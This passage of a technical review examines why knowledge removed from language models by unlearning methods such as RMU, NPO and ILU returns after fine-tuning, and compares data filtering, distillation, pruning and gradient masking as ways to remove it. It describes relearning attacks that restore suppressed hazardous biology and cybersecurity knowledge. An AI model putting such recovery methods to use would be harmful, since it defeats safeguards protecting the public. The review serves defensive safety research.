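The output for each forgotten question falls by $11\eta$, of which $10\eta$ comes from the common part $c$. The output for other authors falls by $10\eta$, all from $c$. Suppose gradient descent then trains the readout on ten of these other authors until their outputs return to normal. This adds about $9.1\eta\,c$ to the readout, which reverses 83% of the drop for every forgotten question.

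If the ten forgotten questions had ten different forms, no common part would build up. Each output would fall by $2\eta$, half of it through the author's own vector, and training on a form that none of the questions used would restore nothing. Yoon and colleagues propose a remedy that follows the same idea, called syntactic diversification, in which a language model paraphrases the forget questions into varied forms before unlearning starts.

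In their experiments with gradient ascent, this lowered the similarity between the forget questions and the relearning questions from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 unlearning steps, relearning restored none of the names, and supplying the start of the answer no longer revealed them. Unlearning also took fewer steps and did less harm, with an average score on retained authors of 0.31 instead of 0.16. But the relearning data still used the original form, which the new forget set largely avoided. Relearning data with equally varied forms would be a harder test, as would facts learned in pretraining.

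### Whether topic and form can be reconciled

Yoon and colleagues' results undermine BLUR's ranking but don't show that form is always the main factor. They attribute BLUR's scores to similarity of form, but the differences on that measure are too small to explain much. The three Harry Potter texts differ by only about 0.01, and the filler's score of 0.18 is probably close to what any two unrelated texts would score.

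In other experiments, fine-tuning restored facts even though its data took a different form from the unlearned text. Deeb and Roger used plain sentences to unlearn facts and four-option questions to restore them. Hu and colleagues took a model that had unlearned WMDP and fine-tuned it on general text about the subject. Its accuracy rose from 24.7% to 47.8% with English text and to 43.8% with German text, which shares the topic but almost none of the wording. After fine-tuning on gibberish, accuracy was 25.1%. Some of the gain may come from repairing a generally damaged model, but similar wording can't explain it.

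Both accounts could be right if topic and form are both proxies for overlap between gradients. Yoon and colleagues found that, in the unlearned model, the gradient from the forgotten questions was much closer in direction to the gradient from questions of the same form than to the gradient from questions about the same authors. Which kind of text produces this overlap may depend on what the examples in the forget set have in common. TOFU's name questions share a form but concern different people, so suppression attaches to the form. WMDP's research papers share a topic but vary in wording, so suppression may attach to the topic. One test would be to unlearn the same facts using forget sets with uniform and varied wording, then relearn from text with the same form and text on the same topic.

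### Training unlearning to survive unrelated tasks

If fine-tuning restores knowledge by repairing features that other tasks use, unlearning should last longer when it leaves those features alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, offer an indirect test. Their method, invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), adds a penalty to an existing unlearning loss:

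$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ILU}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}}(\theta) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial}{\partial w} \mathcal{L}_D(w \cdot f_\theta) \Big|_{w=1} \right)^2$$

$D$ is a dataset unrelated to the forget set, $f_\theta$ is the model's output, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier on that output. The penalty is zero when scaling the output slightly up or down would not lower the loss on $D$. It is a simplified check of how much fine-tuning on $D$ would change the model, because it tests only the output's scale rather than every weight.

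Wang and colleagues used school mathematics problems as $D$ and then fine-tuned the unlearned models on six tasks, including mathematics, sorting news articles and judging the tone of film reviews. The table gives Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, averaged over the tasks and over three points in each fine-tuning run. The original model scored 64%.

| Method | After unlearning | During later fine-tuning |
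|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32% | 58% |
| RMU with ILU | 32% | 35% |
| NPO | 48% | 53% |
| NPO with ILU | 44% | 44% |

The protection extended to the five tasks not used in the penalty, and adding more datasets to the penalty did not improve it. The protection was weaker against relearning on 60 examples from the forget set, which raised the accuracy of RMU with ILU from 32% to 46%. This follows from the mechanism, because forget examples share more with the suppressed material than mathematics does.

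Wang and colleagues also compared how unlearning and later fine-tuning changed the weights. After unlearning with NPO, the cosine between the two changes was −0.41, so fine-tuning partly reversed what unlearning had done to the weights. With ILU the cosine was 0.09, so the two changes were nearly perpendicular and fine-tuning no longer reversed the earlier one.

ILU gave less protection in the earlier, independent test of six unlearned Llama-3-8B-Instruct models. In that test, fine-tuning on mathematics raised the biology accuracy of the model unlearned using NPO with ILU by about 17 points, while Wang and colleagues report a rise of 3 points for the same method, model and kind of task. Their 3-point figure includes early stages of fine-tuning, which may explain part of the gap. The model unlearned using RMU with ILU also recovered in the independent test, though less than with RMU alone.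 ILU therefore seems to slow recovery without preventing it.

The mechanism does not easily explain the result for RMU without ILU. RMU had lowered Zephyr-7B's general accuracy by less than one point, so fine-tuning the model to sort news articles should have had little damage to repair. Biology accuracy still rose to 58%. A slight disturbance in how the model processes all text may be enough to produce the necessary gradient. Alternatively, RMU may depend on precise weight values, which any sufficiently long training run would disturb.

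## Whether distance in weight space predicts resistance to recovery

If unlearning depends on precise weight values that any long training run would disturb, moving the weights farther might make it last longer. Experiments on image classifiers support this idea, but later work on language models suggests that which weights move matters more than how far they move.

### Distance and linear connection

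Each setting of a model's weights is a point in weight space. The Euclidean distance between an original model $\theta_0$ and an unlearned model $\theta_u$ is

$$\|\theta_u - \theta_0\| = \sqrt{\sum_i (\theta_{u,i} - \theta_{0,i})^2}$$

Linear mode connectivity concerns the straight line between two models. The experimenter mixes their weights in varying proportions,

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_0 + t\,\theta_u$$

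and tests the mixture at several values of $t$ between 0 and 1. The models are linearly connected if every mixture performs about as well as they do. If performance collapses somewhere along the line, a loss barrier separates them.

In the earlier network with two weights, whose output is $uw$ for an input of 1, the settings $(1, 2)$, $(2, 1)$ and $(-1, -2)$ all produce an output of 2. The first two settings are about 1.4 apart, and halfway between them, at $(1.5, 1.5)$, the output is 2.25, which is nearly right. The first and third are about 4.5 apart, and halfway between them both weights are zero and so is the output. Yet all three networks give the same output for every input, so neither a long distance nor a barrier proves that a network has lost anything.

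### Forgotten images that return without being shown

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied image classifiers because they are small enough to retrain from scratch, which provides a true oracle. They mainly used ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, and CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. The forget set was 500 pictures of airplanes.

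An oracle recognizes a typical airplane picture it never trained on, because it trained on many similar ones. High accuracy on typical pictures after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show whether the network retains what it learned from them, and most randomly chosen pictures are typical. So Siddiqui and colleagues selected the most atypical airplanes, using published scores of how consistently models classify each picture. The oracle scored just under 50% on these.

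They then applied about ten unlearning methods to the original network and fine-tuned the results on the retain set alone. After several of the methods, including SCRUB, circuit breakers and training on random labels, accuracy on the forgotten airplanes rose from around 50% to nearly 100%. The oracle's accuracy stayed near 50% after the same fine-tuning. A network therefore couldn't learn to recognize the atypical airplanes from the retained pictures alone, and the unlearned networks must still have held what they had learned from the airplanes in their original training.

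A harder version of the experiment used 500 atypical pictures from all ten classes. The oracle's accuracy on held-out forgotten pictures stayed low even when the fine-tuning data included 100 other forgotten pictures. Many unlearned networks again approached 100% accuracy on the held-out pictures.

Siddiqui and colleagues also fine-tuned on test images, which the network had never trained on, instead of the retain set. After SCRUB, this restored somewhat less of the suppressed knowledge. The retained images may help return the network to its earlier weights. But the test images may also have restored less because CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 of them, so the same number of passes through the data would give fewer gradient steps.

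### Moving the weights on purpose

The methods that failed this test had moved the weights only a short distance, and SCRUB's network was still linearly connected to the original. Two methods resisted better, fine-tuning on the retain set with strong weight decay and a variant that drives many weights towards zero. Both had moved the weights farther and produced a barrier between the new network and the original. A barrier also separated the original network from the oracle, although both had started from the same random weights.

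This pattern could be a coincidence, since the methods differ in many other ways. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore designed three methods to separate the unlearned network from the original:

- Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight, then fine-tunes on the retain set. With a standard deviation of 0.02 and 11 million weights, the noise alone moves the network by about $0.02 \times \sqrt{11{,}000{,}000} \approx 66$.
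- Weight Dist Reg fine-tunes on the retain set with an added term that rewards distance from the original.
- Connectivity-based fine-tuning raises the loss at the midpoint between the two networks, which creates a barrier.

Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg produced the largest distances in weight space and resisted recovery much better than earlier methods. Connectivity-based fine-tuning produced a larger barrier than the other methods but a fairly short distance, and it resisted recovery less. Siddiqui and colleagues concluded that distance was the more reliable predictor. They also tested TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training so that the model learns to withstand them. TAR added no resistance when applied to networks after unlearning with other methods, while Weight Dist Reg and connectivity-based fine-tuning usually added a lot.

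These interventions are better evidence than the original pattern, but their results varied. Connectivity-based fine-tuning did well on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. On ResNet-34, a network nearly twice as large, Weight Dist Reg became vulnerable, perhaps because the researchers had not retuned its settings.

The methods that resisted best also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test pictures. A network that has lost some general skill would do worse on atypical airplanes too, so part of the resistance may be damage. Comparing methods at equal test accuracy would help separate resistance from damage.

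### Which weights fine-tuning can move

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues argue in *Distance Is Not Enough* (August 2026) that resistance depends on where unlearning changes the weights. They start from the same rule as CIR, that the gradient for a weight in a linear layer is the gradient at its output multiplied by the activation at its input. If that activation is zero throughout the fine-tuning data, the gradient never changes the weight. This is also why, in the variance account, relearning is slow along directions in which the data produce only small activations.

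Suppose an input has the value 2 on forgotten dates and 0 on all retained text, and unlearning changes its weight from 0.5 to 0. Fine-tuning on retained text never changes that weight, so the edit persists even though it moved the model by only 0.5. Fine-tuning on other forgotten dates could restore the weight, because the input would be nonzero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they also describe the argument as local, since training can change the inputs themselves.

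Few inputs in a language model are completely silent on one kind of text, so Chen and colleagues use ratios. Let $W_{ij}$ be the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$, and let $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ be the average sizes of that input on forget and retain text. They score each weight's importance to the two kinds of text as

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r + \epsilon}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f + \epsilon}$$

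where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With $D_{ij}$ as the squared change in each weight, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap is

$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D)$$

Calculating the cosines involves flattening each table of numbers into one long vector. A high score means unlearning mostly changed weights that matter for the forget text and little else. Computing the score requires no fine-tuning.

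Take two weights of size 1. The first has an input of size 4 on forget text and 1 on retain text, and the second has the reverse, so $F = (4, 0.25)$ and $R = (0.25, 4)$. Changing only the first weight gives a score of about $0.998 - 0.062 = 0.94$. Changing both equally gives 0, whatever the size of the change. If we ranked edits by distance, a huge equal change to both weights would count as more robust than a small change to the first alone.

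Chen and colleagues tested such an untargeted change by adding random noise to the feed-forward weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The noise moved the model a distance of 404, close to the 443 for their own unlearning method, but accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%. Fine-tuning had almost nothing to restore, so the long distance would have been misleading as a predictor of resistance. The alignment gap, multiplied by 100, was 9.20 for their method, 0.39 for the noise and 0.19 for RMU, although RMU had hidden more knowledge than the noise.

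### How well the alignment gap predicts recovery

The main test used TOFU's invented authors and two Llama 3.2 models, with one and three billion parameters. The researchers applied five unlearning methods with three sizes of forget set and had 30 models after excluding collapsed ones. They then fine-tuned each model for one pass over both the forget and retain sets.

Recovery here means the rise in extraction strength, the share of an answer that a model can complete from its opening. The fine-tuning data contained the answers, so some of the rise could be new learning, but oracle models trained without the forgotten authors gained at most 0.03.

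The table shows rank correlations with recovery. A value of $-1$ would mean that models with higher scores always recovered less, and 0 would mean no consistent relationship. The last row leaves out the researchers' own method, which they built on the same principle as the score.

| Models compared | Distance | Alignment gap |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | −0.36 | −0.78 |
| 24, without their own method | −0.10 | −0.74 |

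For the larger model without their own method, the correlation for distance was $+0.13$, so models that had moved farther recovered slightly more.

The individual scores in the paper's appendix cast doubt on the last column. Ranking the 24 models by the listed distances reproduces the reported $-0.10$. Ranking them by the listed alignment gaps gives only about $-0.3$, or about $-0.4$ with the most favorable ordering of tied scores. The paper doesn't explain why this differs from the reported value. On these figures, the alignment gap is still a better predictor than distance, but a much weaker one than reported.

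The score also distinguishes poorly between dense methods, which change nearly every weight a little and all score close to zero. Chen and colleagues say that it separates these methods from selective edits better than it ranks them. In the three-billion-parameter model with the smallest forget set, RMU had the highest score of the dense methods, four times NPO's, but its extraction strength rose by 0.65 while NPO's rose by 0.07. The score is therefore a poor basis for choosing between NPO and RMU.

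### Pruning the weights that matter for forgetting

Chen and colleagues' own method, Forget-Retain Pruning, sets a small share of the feed-forward weights, usually 3%, to zero. It ranks the weights in each row by their importance to the forget text, subtracts a penalty for importance to the retain text, and favors large weights so that the edit has an effect.

The table gives extraction strength for the one-billion-parameter model after it unlearned 10% of TOFU. The last two columns show the effect of fine-tuning on both the forget and the retain set.

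| Model | General ability after unlearning | After unlearning | After 1 pass | After 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.593 | 0.060 | 0.068 | 0.365 |
| RMU | 0.581 | 0.035 | 0.461 | 0.999 |
| NPO | 0.568 | 0.085 | 0.137 | 0.820 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning | 0.405 | 0.062 | 0.120 | 0.752 |

Pruning slowed recovery, but after ten passes the pruned model reproduced about twice as much as the oracle. Judged by how much training recovery takes, pruning had still suppressed much of the material rather than removing it. The pruned model also lost nearly a third of its general ability. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, pruning lowered accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 42.9%, and fine-tuning on retained text didn't raise it. But accuracy on general questions fell from 78.8% to 66.8%, far more than under RMU.

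A comparison with Selective Pruning, an earlier method that removes whole neurons, gives more direct evidence about placement. When both methods had moved the one-billion-parameter model a distance of about 120, extraction strength rose by 0.144 after Selective Pruning and by 0.049 after Forget-Retain Pruning. Distance can't explain this gap, but general ability might, since it was 0.499 after Selective Pruning and 0.366 after Forget-Retain Pruning.

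With a stronger penalty for harming retained text, Forget-Retain Pruning left the smaller model with slightly more general ability than Selective Pruning did. The average rise was then 0.102 with Forget-Retain Pruning and 0.113 with Selective Pruning. On the larger model, the rises were 0.102 and 0.257, but Forget-Retain Pruning left slightly less general ability. Placement therefore seems to matter, but the size of its effect depends on the model and on how much damage the comparison allows.

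### What happens between the original and the unlearned model

Linear connectivity predicted even less than distance in these language models. Chen and colleagues found no barrier in 42 models unlearned with gradient difference, NPO, RMU or Forget-Retain Pruning, and only Selective Pruning produced one. This measure therefore did not distinguish the most resistant method from the least resistant.

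In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (July 2026) tested 16 mixtures along the line between an original and an unlearned model to find out when forgetting appears. The model's behavior often stayed close to the original for much of the way, then forgetting increased sharply. On a benchmark of news articles and books, word-for-word recall faded before knowledge of the content did.

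Cheng and Amiri conclude that unlearning first suppresses the wording and later produces deeper forgetting. Another explanation is that long quotations are easier to disrupt. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, it reproduces a 50-token passage about 61% of the time. At 0.95 per token, this falls to 8%, though a one-token answer would still be right 95% of the time. The benchmark measures overlap in wording rather than perfect copies, so the effect would be milder but in the same direction. The mixtures also aren't stages of training, because gradient descent doesn't usually follow a straight line through weight space.

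The same study mixed the weights of unlearned models with those of oracles. Most pairs weren't smoothly connected on measures of forgetting, even when their general ability was similar, with NPO the exception. Cheng and Amiri take a missing connection as a sign that the two models work differently inside, which fits the view that unlearning seldom produces the model that retraining would. However, NPO's smooth connection doesn't show that it removes knowledge, since its models also recover quickly.

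### Sharp minima

Distance measures how far unlearning moved the weights, while the sharp-minimum account concerns how far they must move to undo it. Training ends near a minimum of the unlearning loss, and if that minimum is sharp, a small step in some direction raises the loss a lot. For a single weight with the loss $\frac{1}{2}a\theta^2$, raising the loss by 0.5 from its minimum takes a step of 1 when the curvature $a$ is 1, but only 0.1 when $a$ is 100. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes NPO models as fragile for this reason.

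The account comes from Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*. They propose unlearning with sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, which seeks weights whose whole neighborhood has a low loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The inner maximum imitates an attacker who may change the weights by any $\delta$ up to length $\rho$. To first order, the most harmful change follows the gradient, so the forget term becomes approximately

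$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \rho\,\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\|$$

Each training step moves the weights a distance $\rho$ up the gradient, computes a new gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. Fan and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.01. A value of 0.001 gave little protection, and 0.1 interfered with unlearning.

They tested the method on Zephyr-7B and the WMDP biology questions, fine-tuning the model on a few examples from the forget set to test relearning. The table gives accuracy on these questions.

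| Relearning data | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| 20 examples, 1 pass | 43% | 30% |
| 20 examples, 3 passes | 63% | 41% |
| 60 examples, 1 pass | 63% | 55% |

SAM slowed recovery, especially with few examples, but 60 examples still restored most of the lost accuracy. Other ways of smoothing the loss, such as averaging it over random changes to the weights, also helped, but less. Cheng and Amiri found that averaging several unlearned models slowed recovery during fine-tuning on Wikipedia text. Unlearning had already lowered general accuracy from about 58% in the original model to 44% under NPO and 42% with SAM, so some of the recovery may come from repairing general damage.

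Later tests found smaller benefits. In Xiao and colleagues' comparison, SAM sometimes reduced recovery slightly, but its effect was inconsistent and it often reduced general ability. The exception was cybersecurity, where SAM did well when combined with CIR. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) tested relearning on 200 forgotten examples. After 50 steps, verbatim recall was higher with SAM than without it, at 6.8 against 3.8. After 100 steps, it was slightly lower with SAM, at 16.6 against 18.5, and the knowledge score was also lower, at 33.1 against 36.4.

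Results on images are more consistent but also modest. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) retrained unlearned CIFAR-100 classifiers on the whole forget set for one pass. A version of SAM reduced the resulting gain in accuracy in 17 of 18 comparisons. When the original training was ordinary and the unlearning used plain gradient ascent at the smallest learning rate, the gain fell only from 8.6 to 8.5 points. The largest reductions, of about five or six points, came with an unlearning method designed to find a sharp minimum for the forget set. Flatter minima therefore seem to delay recovery, but how much depends heavily on the method and the data.

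### What a small linear change also predicts

Several of these findings would follow if unlearning only made a roughly linear change in a few directions of the hidden state. Such a change moves the weights only a little. For example, rotating a matrix's inputs by 90 degrees in one plane changes a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix with evenly spread entries by about 3% of its Frobenius norm, even if later layers can no longer use the result. A mixture of the original and unlearned weights would make part of the change, so a barrier on retained text would be unlikely.

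Recovery from retained data also fits this explanation if the retained examples use some of the displaced directions. Training on the other pictures could then restore the forgotten knowledge of airplanes by repairing a component shared by both kinds of picture.

A small change to the hidden state only partly explains the sharpness that Fan and colleagues found. If a small correction restores the knowledge, the forget loss must change steeply along the direction of that correction. But Fan and colleagues plotted the loss along random directions. In a model with seven billion weights, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.00001 with any one chosen direction, so the plots would almost certainly miss a single steep one. The sharpness they found must therefore involve many directions in weight space, which a small change to the hidden state doesn't by itself imply.

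Explaining other findings requires a claim about the weights. The linear account describes how the hidden states changed, but two different edits to the weights can produce the same hidden states on the forget text. According to the gradient argument, fine-tuning on retained text will reverse one edit and leave the other if the two edits use different inputs. If the difference between the two pruning methods at equal distance isn't due to their difference in general ability, it also comes from which weights changed. The classifiers that Siddiqui and colleagues pushed far from their starting point resisted recovery either because the push destroyed stored information or because it left the network too damaged to use it. Lee and colleagues also add noise to the weights, but then distill the damaged model to restore its general ability.

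## What removing a capability from the weights takes

A developer can keep a model from ever learning a capability or remove the capability after training. If either approach succeeds, the capability is absent, and teaching it to the model should take about as much training as an oracle needs, a ratio near 1. A developer can also try to make a capability harder to learn than it would be for a new model, without reducing general ability. Success would mean a ratio well above 1, which is not evidence that the capability is absent.

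### Leaving the material out of training

The most direct way to keep knowledge out of a model is to filter it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on the dangerous biology for which WMDP's questions are a proxy.

The filter had two stages. The first used a list of technical terms that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics. It kept every document with fewer than two of these terms, which was about 92% of the pretraining text. In the second stage, a small classifier judged whether each remaining document was about those topics or only shared their vocabulary. The whole process used less than 1% of the training compute. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with at least two listed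 terms.

The filtered models scored about the same as random guessing when they judged each possible answer separately, and they showed no loss of unrelated abilities. Ordinary multiple-choice scores were less reliable, because always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the original biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

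The filtered models also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text on the topic, more than ten times what defenses added after training withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breakers but didn't raise the filtered models' biology scores, as one would expect if those models had nothing to recover.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues placed a paper's abstract before a question about it, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breakers to the filtered models largely prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning together with a helpful passage in the prompt.

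Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for general tendencies. In other experiments, models trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to make toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as toxicity doesn't depend on precise facts.

A filter can also act on individual tokens. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that this gives a better trade-off between removing unwanted abilities and keeping the rest than removing whole documents, and that the advantage grows with model size. But the paper's classifier selects tokens by topic, which only roughly indicates which tokens teach the unwanted capability.

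### Copying an unlearned model into new weights

Filtering requires developers to label an enormous body of text and train a new model. Lee and colleagues' experiments with oracles suggested a way to avoid most of the labeling, because a student with random starting weights could copy an oracle's outputs without gaining a head start on the forgotten skills. Their method, Unlearn-and-Distill, replaces the oracle with an ordinary unlearned model and trains a new network to reproduce that model's next-token probabilities on unlabeled text.

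The experiments used gradient difference, RMU and a method that makes outputs more uniform for the unlearning step. In both the Korean and the arithmetic experiments, the new networks relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models they were trained to copy, and some were nearly as slow as the oracle. The unlearning step needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.

This works because the new network learns only from the unlearned model's outputs. The unlearned model may still have the weights that process Korean, but if its outputs show no knowledge of Korean, the new network has nothing to learn it from.

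The method therefore depends on how well the first model's outputs hide the capability. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the model with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division. The uniform-output method did better on both, with 80% and 1.3%. A copy of the RMU model was less resistant than a copy of the uniform-output model, but more resistant than the RMU model itself.

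### Damaging the old weights and repairing them

Training a new network from scratch is expensive. Lee and colleagues' second method, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, or UNDO, starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model instead. It has three steps:

1. Unlearn the capability with an existing method.
2. Copy the unlearned model, shrink the copy's weights and add random noise.
3. Train the damaged copy to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs.

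The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise of the kind used to start a new network. The number $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard, and $\beta$ sets the size of the noise. When both are 1, the copy is a completely new network, as in Unlearn-and-Distill.

In the earlier network with two weights, the damage roughly doubles the time needed to relearn. Unlearning left the network with $u = 0$ and $w = 1.73$, and it relearned its old output in about 60 steps, compared with 300 for the oracle. Damage with $\alpha = 0.6$ and no noise shrinks $w$ to 0.69. The unlearned network and the damaged copy both output zero, so the third step has no error to correct and $w$ stays at 0.69. Relearning then takes about 120 steps.

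Suppose another pair of weights, both equal to $\sqrt{2}$, produces a retained output of 2. The same damage reduces this output to 0.32. The unlearned model still outputs 2, so training the damaged model to match it restores the output. UNDO thus weakens both capabilities but rebuilds only the one that appears in the unlearned model's outputs, which reduces what the new model inherits from the old weights.

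In the Korean and arithmetic experiments, Lee and colleagues fixed $\beta$ at 0.1 and tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8. They trained each damaged copy until it regained at least 95% of the unlearned model's performance on retained material or completed one pass through the pretraining data. More damage made relearning slower but took longer to repair. An $\alpha$ of 0.2 was enough to help noticeably with Korean, while arithmetic needed about 0.55. The amount of noise mattered much less than $\alpha$, and shrinking the weights without noise could also work.

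At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of an oracle model trained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute. That comparison counts training steps, but each distillation step also runs the unlearned model to get its outputs. This adds roughly a third to the compute per step when the unlearned model is the same size as the one being trained, so the real saving may be smaller.

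The results on WMDP were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about two billion parameters, using $\alpha = 0.25$ and no noise. The model relearned both biology and cybersecurity more slowly, but its general accuracy was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods balanced resistance to relearning with general ability about as well. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, because they used only 0.015% as much text as its original training.

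Another reason may be that the damage was mild. Shrinking the weights by a quarter raises the relearning time in the two-weight example from 60 steps to only about 80. Longer repair would improve the model's general ability, but it might not remove more of what the old weights still held.

### Confining a capability to chosen weights

Removal would be easier if a capability occupied its own part of the network. *Gradient Routing* (2024) presents a training method intended to achieve this. The method masks gradients according to the training example, so that examples on a chosen topic update only a chosen region. The developer can then delete that region.

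*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called selective gradient masking. The method reserves a few attention heads and feed-forward neurons in each layer for the unwanted topic, and each training text's label determines which weights that text can change.

| Label on the text | Reserved weights | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forget | Updated | Frozen |
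| Retain | Switched off | Updated |
| None | Updated | Updated |

During training, the developer switches off the reserved weights on retain text so that the rest of the network learns to work without them, then sets them to zero once training ends. Forget-Retain Pruning also sets weights to zero, but it has to find them after training, when the unwanted knowledge may already share weights with the model's other knowledge.

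The unlabeled texts matter because real labels are incomplete. If the network already handles the unwanted topic with the reserved weights, an unlabeled text on that topic should mostly update those weights too. Shilov and colleagues tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the capability to remove. When 20% of the Spanish text had no label, the network trained on 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. After they deleted the reserved weights, it performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary network trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. This leakage into the remaining weights fell as the networks grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

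They then removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment. They fine-tuned each model on text that was half biology, and the table shows how much fine-tuning it took to match an ordinary model's loss on biology.

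| Method | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

With the model trained without biology articles as the oracle, the cost ratio is about 1.1 for selective gradient masking and 0.15 for RMU. The masked model therefore had no measurable head start. Before measuring the loss, Shilov and colleagues fitted a new bias to each model's output scores so that very low probabilities for biology terms could not by themselves make the knowledge look absent. A similar bias change had restored the suppressed feature in Samanta and colleagues' small networks.

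The masked model was slightly worse on general text, as if it had been trained with 5–6% less compute, which could have slowed relearning a little. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model stopped early at the same general loss, the two relearning curves met in the later stages. Selective gradient masking thus approximates filtering and tolerates missing labels better. These models are small, and the tests measure prediction loss rather than the ability to answer questions.

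### When the architecture allows separate removal

Some networks may separate capabilities more readily than others. Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, compared ordinary ReLU networks with bilinear networks, whose layers compute

$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx)$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors. Each bilinear neuron multiplies one weighted sum of the inputs by another, so it can respond to the product of two inputs and ignore a third. A ReLU neuron has only one weighted sum, so a ReLU network has to approximate a product with many neurons, each of which may respond to several inputs.

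Nema and colleagues trained both kinds of network on the target

$$y = x_1^\top A x_2 + x_2^\top B x_3$$

and then tried to remove the term with $A$ and keep the term with $B$. If each input is a single number, $A$ and $B$ are both 1, and the inputs are 3, 2 and 5, the target is $6 + 10 = 16$, and the network should output 10 after removal. The terms are hard to separate because both use $x_2$.

The bilinear network developed neurons that each contributed to only one term. Nema and colleagues could delete neurons to remove nearly all of the unwanted term while keeping more than 90% of the accuracy on the other. In the ReLU network, most neurons contributed to both terms, and deleting them damaged both in proportion.

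Their mathematical analysis explains when clean removal is possible. It assumes very small training steps, a squared loss, small starting weights and components that lie in perpendicular directions. If $c_i$ is the learned strength of component $i$ and $s_i$ its target strength, then

$$\frac{dc_i}{dt} = -(a_i^2 + b_i^2)(c_i - s_i)$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the sizes of the two sets of weights along that component. No other component appears in the equation, so training one towards zero leaves the rest alone.

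The equation also shows why separation doesn't guarantee removal. After unlearning, how fast a component returns depends on $a_i^2 + b_i^2$, even when $c_i$ is zero. In the two-weight network, this sum is 3 after unlearning but 0.0002 in the oracle. Structural removal requires both sets of weights to shrink. Deleting a neuron that serves only the unwanted component does this, but gradient training may shrink only one set.

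The tasks were small and had a known algebraic structure, and the main experiments measured how well capabilities separate rather than how fast they return. The perpendicular directions also matter, because no linear edit can separate two features that share one direction. Multiplication in the architecture isn't enough by itself, since Deeb and Roger could restore pretrained facts in Llama 3 8B, which, like other Llama models, already uses a related kind of multiplication in its feed-forward layers.

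### Closing the routes that learning uses

Gradient sealing is meant to make a model harder to teach than one that lacks the knowledge. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a property of the activation function in many language models. In these models, a feed-forward neuron has a gate that passes a weighted sum $z$ through $\text{SiLU}(z) = z/(1 + e^{-z})$. The slope of this function is 0.5 at $z = 0$, about $-0.01$ at $-6$ and about $-0.0004$ at $-10$. The gradient for the gate's weights is proportional to this slope, so training hardly changes the weights of a gate whose $z$ is strongly negative.

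The method first fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on examples of the forbidden material and records which gates have higher values of $z$ afterward. It discards the copy, returns to the original weights and trains with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seal}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}} \left[ \max(0, \; z - \tau)^2 \right]$$

averaged over the selected gates, where $\tau$ is a negative threshold. The full loss also includes a term that suppresses the forbidden answers and one that preserves ordinary abilities.

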